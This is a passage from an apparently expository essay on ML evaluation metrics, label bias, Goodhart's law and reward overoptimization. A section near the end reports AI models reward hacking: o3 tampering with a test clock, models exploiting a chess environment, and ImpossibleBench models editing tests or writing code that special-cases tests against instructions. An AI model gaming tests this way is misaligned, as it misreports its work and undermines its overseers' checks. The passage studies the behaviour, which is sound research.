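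Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took the 99.8% figure from a news report about a real skin cancer app. The report's headline gives it as the accuracy rate "in ruling out cancer", which may mean the share of the app's "no" answers that are right. That metric differs from accuracy, but the program that always says "no" would also score 99.8% on it in the population above.

### How to balance them

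The program flags a mole when its estimated probability of melanoma reaches some threshold. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the program's sensitivity to 60% and increases its specificity to 99.5%.

| | Always "no" | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 499 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 94.99% | 99.42% |
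| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 79.75% |
| Precision | (nobody flagged) | 3.5% | 19.4% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The low threshold finds 60 more melanomas than the high one but raises 4,491 more false alarms, or about 75 for each extra melanoma. The hospitals should therefore use the low threshold only if missing a melanoma is worse than raising about 75 false alarms.

The F1 score in the last row is a popular way to combine precision and recall into one number. It belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable parameter $\beta$:

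$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot \text{precision}\cdot \text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. A doctor who thinks misses are much worse than false alarms might try $\beta = 2$, but the high threshold still scores higher, at 0.42 to 0.15. The low threshold scores higher only when $\beta$ is above about 6.5. A doctor who believes a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms would find it hard to guess that number, and it would change if melanoma were more common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that, in general, the effect of $\beta$ is not linear, so it is hard to set and hard for an outside auditor to work out what priorities went into it.

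They consider it more transparent to report the metrics separately. But then someone has to set a minimum for each one, and the same priorities determine whether the minimum is strict for sensitivity and lenient for precision, or the reverse.

Another common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. It covers every threshold, so it is the same for the last two columns of the table and can't help anyone choose between them.

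If the hospitals can settle on a $U$, they can work out the threshold directly. Flagging a mole with probability $p$ of melanoma risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of $1-p$. Clearing it risks a miss, at an expected cost of $pU$. Flagging is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+U}$$

The original melanoma program's threshold of 50% is right only if $U = 1$. If $U = 75$, the threshold should be about 1.3%. This assumes the program's probabilities are accurate for the people it screens, so that about 1.3% of the moles to which it gives a 1.3% probability are melanomas.

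### What data to measure on

The 4,000 photographs the engineers held back for testing all show moles that a doctor decided to biopsy. Suppose 400 of them are melanomas. With the same sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, the program flags 360 melanomas and 180 harmless moles, so its precision is 67%, compared with 3.5% in the general population. Its precision is higher because melanoma is 50 times as common in the test photographs.

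Even the sensitivity and specificity may not hold outside the test set. The harmless moles in the set looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, so they are probably harder to tell from melanomas than ordinary moles are. The set also contains no melanomas that doctors failed to suspect.

Since melanoma can look different across populations, engineers also have to decide whom the test set should represent. The usual method is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen properties, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test sets. Each added property divides the photographs into smaller groups. Suppose only 12 of the 400 melanomas are on dark skin, and the program catches nine. Its measured sensitivity for that group is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%.

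When there are too few photographs to match the patient population on every combination of properties, developers often match each property separately. A test set can then have the right share of women and of Black patients but almost no Black women, and poor performance on that group may go unnoticed. Deciding which groups get enough photographs for a reliable performance figure is a value judgement.

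Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also describe bootstrapping, in which engineers draw many new test sets from the existing one and see how much the score varies. This shows how much the result depends on which photographs happened to be in the test set, but it can't show how the program would do on people who aren't in the photographs.

### What score is good enough

A natural standard is for the program to do as well as a person, but this leaves open whether it has to match the average dermatologist or the best one, and on every metric or just one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while general practitioners refer anyone else with a suspicious mole. They argue that the program has to be better than the dermatologists if it replaces the yearly checks, but that a lower standard may be enough if it only assists the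 general practitioners. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't give a number.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, want organizations to compare a program with what they do now, including their informal biases. They cite a system for reducing pretrial jail time, which its developers compared with the rule court services already used to set priorities. They add that many organizations resist such comparisons because their current practice is embarrassing. The standard is practical, but a program can meet it and still do a lot of harm if current practice is very bad.

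In aviation, engineers can start from a level of harm they consider acceptable and work back to the score. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing plane approaches a no-entry sign. The safety analysis classes a lost warning as a minor failure, in part because the pilots also look out for the signs. Aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system, assumes two signs per flight, and arrives at a failure probability of two in 10,000 for the sign detector.

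The detector takes 12 images in the time it has to detect a sign. Suppose it confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six of them. If misses on different images are independent, the network can miss about 12% of images and still meet the target. If misses affect all 12 images together, as when fog hides the sign, it can miss only 0.02%. The required score therefore depends on an assumption about how errors cluster and on the judgement that a lost warning is minor. That judgement would have to change if the pilots stopped looking out for signs.

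### What a system does and what people use it for

A program can do well on its performance measures and still be the wrong tool. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, explain why with a distinction from the philosophy of technology. An artifact's effect function is the effect that people want its behaviour to have, and its purpose function is the state of affairs that this effect should contribute to. The effect function of an electric screwdriver is to tighten or loosen screws, while its purpose function might be to hang a painting.

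The effect function of a learning system is usually a prediction or a classification. The melanoma program labels photographs, and the hospitals might use the labels to decide whom a dermatologist sees first. Sensitivity, precision and the other metrics score only the labels. Ratti and Zuchowski describe three ways the two functions can diverge.

The purpose itself may be misguided. Some developers have built systems to detect criminality from photographs of faces, although no established theory of crime supports the idea that criminality is visible in a face. If such a system scored well, the sensible response would be to look for a flaw in the data.

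A system's output may also clash with the knowledge or norms of the field that uses it. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that a learning system could tell tumours from normal tissue with 95% to 100% accuracy by traces of microbial DNA. Gihawi and colleagues invalidated the result in 2023. The supposedly microbial sequences could be human, partly because databases of microbes contain a lot of mislabelled human DNA. Many of the microbes the system picked out had no known link to human disease, and some live in extreme environments where there are no people. A microbiologist could have seen from the list of species, but not from the accuracy, that something was wrong.

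Finally, the effect a measure tracks may be unable to serve the purpose at all. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a system that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was correct in the data, because hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia aggressively. But triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, depends on how likely a patient is to die without that treatment, which even a perfect score on predicting deaths would not have shown.

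Caruana and colleagues recommended simpler models that doctors can understand. Ratti and Zuchowski think it is better to document what the data represent, in this case the risk of death under current treatment. The two remedies work well together, since people can only document influences they have thought of, and doctors may notice others by reading a simpler model.

### How the action changes the measure

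The right measure also depends on what people do with a prediction. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, distinguishes three situations. A spam filter decides about each email separately, so the numbers of right and wrong labels matter. An emergency department ranks its patients but eventually treats them all, so the whole ranking matters, and AUROC is a reasonable measure. A hiring committee interviews only a few applicants, so only the top of the ranking matters.

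For this last kind of case Shmueli recommends a measure called lift. If $m$ of $N$ people have a melanoma, and $m_n$ of them are among the $n$ people with the highest scores, then

$$\text{lift}(n) = \frac{m_n/n}{m/N}$$

Lift is how many times more melanomas the hospitals find by following the ranking than by picking $n$ people at random.

Suppose the dermatologists have only 619 free appointments. With the high threshold, the program flags exactly 619 people, and the dermatologists find 120 melanomas among them, a lift of 97. With the low threshold, it flags 5,170 people. If the hospitals offer these people the appointments first come, first served, the dermatologists will find about 22 melanomas. So even hospitals that consider a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, and would otherwise use the low threshold, should now use the high one.

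Shmueli finds it alarming that researchers rarely use lift. One search of a large engineering library found 21 papers that mentioned lift or a closely related chart, and 99,195 that mentioned other measures. The real gap is probably smaller, because the search terms for the other measures included "sensitivity" and "recall", which are common words in engineering.

De Unánue and Sobrino go further, holding that because resources are always finite, the only metrics that matter are precision and recall among the top $k$ cases that an organization can act on. They regard measures such as accuracy and AUROC as noise. They consider the choice of $k$ political because it determines how much to spend on a problem. Their claim about metrics goes a little too far, since the number of appointments can change from month to month, and the hospitals then need a program that also ranks cases accurately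 below the current cutoff.

The action that follows a prediction matters even when resources aren't short. Ratti and Zuchowski suggest sensitivity and specificity for diagnosis, where healthy and sick people both matter. For a program that searches patient records for mentions of a disease, they suggest precision and recall, because almost every entry is irrelevant and skipping those entries deserves little credit. They also cite guidelines for clinical trials of AI that ask developers to state what doctors should do at what probability, such as cutting out a mole at 80%. By the formula above, a threshold of 80% means that a needless operation counts four times as much as a miss. That weighting may be reasonable if doctors keep watching the remaining moles, but it would be absurd if they ignored them.

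### Predicting cost in place of need

In the melanoma example, a biopsy settles whether each label is right. Many organizations have no such record of what they care about, so they choose something else as the target variable, the quantity a program learns to predict. A well-known example of a bad choice comes from American health care.

Health systems in the United States run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programs are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the algorithm in this case predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

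Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied this algorithm using data on primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The seller was Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The data included the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get access to all of these. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

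To test for bias, the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ is an outcome, the algorithm is unbiased in this sense when

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{White}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

The algorithm passes when $Y$ is cost but fails when $Y$ is health. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that used the same data, notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm picked for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%.

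Their yearly averages show how costs and health came apart.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 43,539 | 6,079 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |

At the same level of health, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients, according to KevinMD's *The unintended consequences of population health algorithms* (2020), an article on a physicians' blog. The article lists likely reasons, including barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system, and bias in how doctors refer patients. Black patients' average costs were higher, which on its own might suggest that the algorithm would favour them, but they were also much sicker. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, at equal spending, more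 of the Black patients' care was for emergencies such as complications of diabetes.

The researchers then worked with the algorithm's maker on a version whose target included patients' health as well as their spending. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that this reduced the bias by 84%. The original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, so a reduction of that size leaves about 8,000.

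According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the study covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit the researchers acknowledged. They also described the algorithm as typical of a class of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Access to care is unequal elsewhere too, so other algorithms that predict cost probably have a similar bias, though its size could be quite different.

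### Research on target variables since 2019

The case has since become a standard example of label bias, a systematic difference between the outcome in the data and the outcome that people care about. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses it to illustrate the question of whether a prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for comparing possible targets before building a full model. The method can only choose among targets that have been recorded. The paper tests it on 1,024 of the patients, choosing between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

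*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. This is true only if the check tests whether the scores measure use. When Obermeyer and colleagues used ordinary medical records to compare the scores with need, the algorithm clearly failed. The conventional tools worked once someone had specified what the score was supposed to measure.

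Label bias also undermines the common machine learning practice of giving a program all the available data and relying on training to pick out what is useful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that extra data can worsen predictions of the true outcome. Their main example is a program meant to predict whether people will commit crimes but trained on arrest records.

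Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighbourhood has little influence on crime, that person is less likely to offend again, but may be more likely to be arrested again. A program that uses the neighbourhood as an input will therefore be better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

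Suppose a program is trained to predict a proxy for the true outcome, and a new variable could be added to its data. If, among people whose existing data are the same, the variable rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out gives a smaller average squared error on the true outcome. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the variable. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more data generally helps.

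Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also worked with 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county. They had records of later arrests but had to simulate later crimes, because nobody observes all of those. The results show how the best choice of data depends on what one assumes about crime, but not which assumption is true of that county. To apply the rule, engineers need to know how $Z$ relates to the true outcome, and if they had good data on that outcome, they could simply train on it.

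## What happens when a measure is optimized hard

The algorithm that predicted patients' costs used a poor stand-in for need from the start. A measure can also start out as a good stand-in and get worse because people optimize it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he wrote about British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the shorter wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

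As a proverb, the law does not specify how far one can optimize a measure before it fails, or how badly it then fails. Several recent papers try to work this out mathematically.

### Measure, goal and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the equation

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here $M$ is an option's score on the measure, $G$ is how good the option really is, and $\xi$ is the difference between the two. The options could be research papers, plans or settings of a neural network's weights. Optimizing means keeping only the options with a high $M$.

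Papers differ on the sign of $\xi$, and some use both signs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) introduces its model with $G = M + \xi$ but uses the equation above for its results. A large positive $\xi$ means that an option's score is too high under the equation above and too low under the other convention, so applying a result correctly depends on knowing which sign it uses.

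Suppose engineers produce a million versions of the melanoma program and score them all. Let $G$ be a version's real usefulness to the hospitals, normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $\xi$ be independent of $G$, with the same distribution. Then the expected usefulness of a version with score $m$ is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G)+\text{Var}(\xi)}\,m = \frac{m}{2}$$

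A score of 2 predicts a usefulness of 1, and a score of 4 predicts a usefulness of 2. On average, half of a high score is luck, but the engineers should still pick the version with the highest score because it has the highest predicted usefulness. The score is less reliable for telling good versions apart, since its correlation with usefulness is 0.71 over all versions but only about 0.30 among the top 1%.

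This changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the discrepancy is usually zero, but one version in 1,000 has a bug that lets it read the biopsy results from the image file names, which adds 10 points to its score. The bug is equally common in good and bad versions.

| Minimum score | Versions that pass | Of these, with the bug | Average usefulness |
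|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 159,497 | 1,000 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 23,727 | 1,000 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2,349 | 1,000 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,000 | 0.13 |

Setting a modest minimum score helps a lot. But at a minimum of 4, nearly every version that passes has the bug, and since the bug is unrelated to usefulness, those versions are on average about as useful as ones picked at random.

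With a single bug worth exactly 10 points, very strict engineers would be safe again. If they required a score of 12, only the useful versions among those with the bug would pass. A true heavy tail has errors of every size, so there is no such recovery. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through the case of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discrepancy that follows a power law, where the probability of a discrepancy falls as a fixed power of its size. The expected goal rises, drops sharply, and returns to its average of one half. (For another heavy-tailed distribution, the log-normal, their computations showed a second rise after the drop, but they couldn't prove it and warn that the computations may be unreliable.)

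They also suggest, as a rule of thumb for heavy tails, that keeping fewer than the top 49% of options can already be counterproductive when measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% without that risk requires a correlation of 0.99995. The result behind these figures strictly holds only as the discrepancy between them becomes very small, so the 49% is especially rough.

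### Benign, weak and strong cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes by what happens as the required score gets higher and higher.

| Case | What happens to the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum, and the measure stays correlated with it | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed discrepancy |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero | Normal goal and discrepancy |
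| Weak | Its expected value stays below the maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed discrepancy |
| Strong | Its expected value goes to the minimum | Large discrepancies mostly in bad options |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined the cases only by the correlation among the top options, calling a case "weak" if the correlation is near zero and "strong" if it is negative. In the power-law example, bad options need larger errors to pass a high threshold, and larger errors overshoot it by more, so the correlation among the options that pass is negative. This makes the example "strong" under the 2024 definitions, but it is "weak" in the 2025 table because the goal only returns to its average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds to the confusion by using "benign" for the case in the table's top row.

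In a simple example of the weak case, under either definition, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1. As the score rises, the expected goal climbs to 0.9 and stays there, so further optimization neither improves nor harms it.

Selecting by the measure can give a worse result than picking at random only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. This is easy to imagine in the melanoma example, because a program that reads file names doesn't need to analyze the skin. If versions with the bug had an average usefulness of −2, those scoring 4 or more would average about −1.8.

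Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse one such case, in which the goal can't fall below zero and large discrepancies occur when the goal is small. The expected goal shrinks towards zero as $1/m^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the discrepancy averages zero at every value of the goal.

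They also simulated a recommendation algorithm. The simulated user had a fixed taste, but their stated preferences shifted towards more of what they had already seen. The measure underestimated this shift and was otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 points on the goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with a goal and still favor a version that does poorly on that goal.

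### Why the true reward climbs and then drops

So far optimizing has meant choosing from a set of options, but a reinforcement learning algorithm moves gradually from one policy to another. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises at first and then falls.

For a policy $\pi$, let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be how often the program takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later steps for less. The policy's expected total reward is

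$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A reward can be represented as a direction in space, and maximizing it means going as far as possible in that direction. The space is bounded because no action can have a probability above 1 or below 0. After removing the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies, we can measure how much two rewards disagree by the angle between them. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies the same way.

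Suppose a booking program sees suspicious and plainly harmless moles equally often. It books an appointment with probability $x$ for a suspicious mole and $y$ for a harmless one. Its engineers think reassuring healthy people has some value, so they set a reward of 3 for booking a suspicious mole and 1 for booking a harmless one. But a needless appointment takes a place from someone else, and its true reward is −1. For one patient of each kind, the stated reward is $3x + y$ and the true reward is $3x - y$. The angle between the reward vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ is about 37 degrees.

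| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with random choices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| $x$ reaches its limit | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Training moves in the direction that increases the stated reward fastest, so $x$ grows three times as fast as $y$. At first the true reward rises too, because it gains much more from $x$ than it loses from $y$. Once $x$ reaches its maximum of 1, the program can increase the stated reward only by booking more harmless moles, which lowers the true reward.

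With more states and actions, training hits one wall after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stated reward rises less and less steeply along the way. As the path turns further from its initial direction, the true reward becomes more likely to drop, though it doesn't always. In the example, the true reward would rise to the end if a needless appointment had even a slightly positive value, and it cannot drop unless the angle is more than about 18 degrees.

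The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 trials in small simulated environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states. The proxies were blends of randomly drawn pairs of rewards, mixed in different proportions to vary their quality. Engineers don't choose rewards that way, so the figure is weak evidence of how often their rewards fail.

### Stopping early

If engineers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can stop in time. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

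$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

where $R_1$ is the stated reward, without the parts that don't affect the ranking. The left side is the gain in stated reward per unit of distance moved. In the booking example, this gain drops to 0.32 times the length of $R_1$ once $x$ reaches its limit. The sine of 37 degrees is 0.6, so training stops there, with a true reward of 2.33.

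As long as $\theta$ is an upper limit on the angle, the true reward can't fall before training stops. The rule also picks the policy with the best worst case among those that training passes through, but it doesn't find the best policy overall. In the example, the best policy is to book every suspicious mole and no harmless ones, for a true reward of 3, and training on the stated reward moves away from it.

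The rule can stop optimization too early, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle would start to fall, even if most would keep rising. If the engineers had been right about the value of reassurance, stopping early would have lost them 0.33 points out of 4. In the trials the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. If the engineers' limit on the angle is too low, the rule may not protect them at all.

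Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because developers of general-purpose AI can't write down everything they want and so can't know the tail of the discrepancy. They consider the strong case a plausible default for such systems and call for limiting optimization by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst case the likely one, and in the known results for independent discrepancies, the goal ends up at its average rather than its minimum. People can also often measure a goal they can't write down. The hospitals could try successive versions of the program on a few hundred patients, follow them up, and stop when results get worse. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the angle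 from expert judgements. Such measurements don't help with harms that are very rare or take years to appear, and the argument for a fixed limit is strongest for those harms.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

The rise and fall also appears when developers train a language model against a reward model, a network that imitates human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 family, which are now mostly of historical interest.

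Measuring the effect on real raters would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers replaced the raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they called the "gold" reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked how the gold reward changed.

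They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers to each request, and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the answers have the same distribution as at the start and grows as they move away from it. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as its square root, these curves fitted the gold reward:

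$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, generating about 1,400 answers per request would work best, and generating more would make the chosen answer worse.

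Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers thought this might depend on their settings.

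Gao and colleagues think the gold reward fell mostly because of answers unlike any the reward model had trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the training comparisons, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the language model will produce answers that are far too long. Independent normal errors can't explain the results, because with such errors the gold reward would have kept rising.

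The main weakness is that the "true" reward was itself a model, so the experiment measured the gap between two reward models but not the gap between raters' choices and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly imitated the raters would have rewarded that too. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect that their language models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

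*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats this study as its closest predecessor. It notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the number of comparisons, and that other researchers later saw the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's choices. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

### Models that pass impossible tests

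Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It is older than language models. In a 1998 experiment on landing aircraft, an evolutionary algorithm found that an extremely large force would overflow the simulator's arithmetic and count as zero, which earned a perfect score. More recently, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with the clock that a test used to time the model's code. Maier and colleagues report that when researchers told o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess program, the models often exploited flaws in the chess environment.

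It is hard to estimate from such cases how often models cheat, because a normal test result doesn't show whether the solution was honest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by creating tasks that a model could pass only by violating its instructions. They took programming tasks from two standard benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. One version changed the expected answer in a single test, so that a function meant to return 2 had to return 3. Another kept the right test and added one that contradicted it. The instructions told the models to follow the description and, in the strictest wording, to stop and explain if the tests were flawed.

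Eight models were tested on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in large programs, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer. On those with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Passes were far less common on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one changed answer.

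Some models edited the tests despite explicit instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or that counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly. When one task required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a type of object that compared as equal to any string.

More capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Surprisingly, models also passed more of these tasks when the original task was easy.

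These results depend heavily on the setup. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. Letting the models flag a task for a human and quit cut GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9%, but reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but also worsened results on the normal tasks.

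Confusion about what the user wants may therefore explain part of the behaviour. A programmer given a description and a conflicting test might reasonably assume that the test reflects the user's more recent wish. Such confusion doesn't explain why a model would create an object that equals every string, or edit tests that the user has said to leave alone. The experiment also can't show what caused the behaviour, since Zhong and colleagues studied finished models, not their training. Rewarding models for passing tests is an obvious possible cause.

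Having another model read the solutions only partly helps. Claude models caught 86–89% of the violations on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. They sometimes accepted excuses, such as the claim that the code had to stay compatible with older versions.

All eight models came out in 2025 and have newer successors, whose rates could be higher or lower.

### Treating the measure as evidence

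All these failures involve a system that takes its stated measure literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system should instead treat the measure as evidence about what its designer wants. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works there, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

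In one example, Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass and doesn't consider lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximizes the reward will drive straight through it.

To make the idea exact, suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps and of grass squares. Let $w$ be the weights Alice truly wants, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote down, and $D$ the environment she designed them for. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts that a robot produces in $D$ if it follows $\tilde w$. The assumption is that Alice is more likely to write down a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly values in $D$:

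$$P(\tilde w \mid w, D) \propto \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, D) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability before seeing Alice's reward, and $Z(w)$ adds up $\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)$ over all the rewards she could have written instead.

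Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the training map has a six-step dirt route and a four-step shortcut with three steps on grass. Alice can either write a penalty of 2 per grass square, which sends the robot along the dirt, or leave it out, which sends it along the shortcut. If she minds the robot crossing grass that much, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the shortcut −10. With $\beta = 1$, she would write the penalty with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-10})$, or 98%. If she doesn't mind, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 12%. Starting from even odds, a robot that observes the penalty should assign 89% probability to her minding.

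The same calculation gives no information about lava, because the map has none. Alice's reward leads to the same behaviour in training whether a lava square is truly worth −10, 0 or +10 to her, so all three values remain as likely as before.

Suppose the robot meets a new map, with a direct route of five steps that crosses one lava square and a detour of nine steps. If the three values are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximizes the average takes the direct route despite the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the likely rewards. In the worst case the direct route is worth −15 and the detour is worth −9, so the robot takes the detour. Early stopping also guards against the worst case, but among all rewards within a certain angle, whereas here the designer's test situations determine which rewards are still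 possible.

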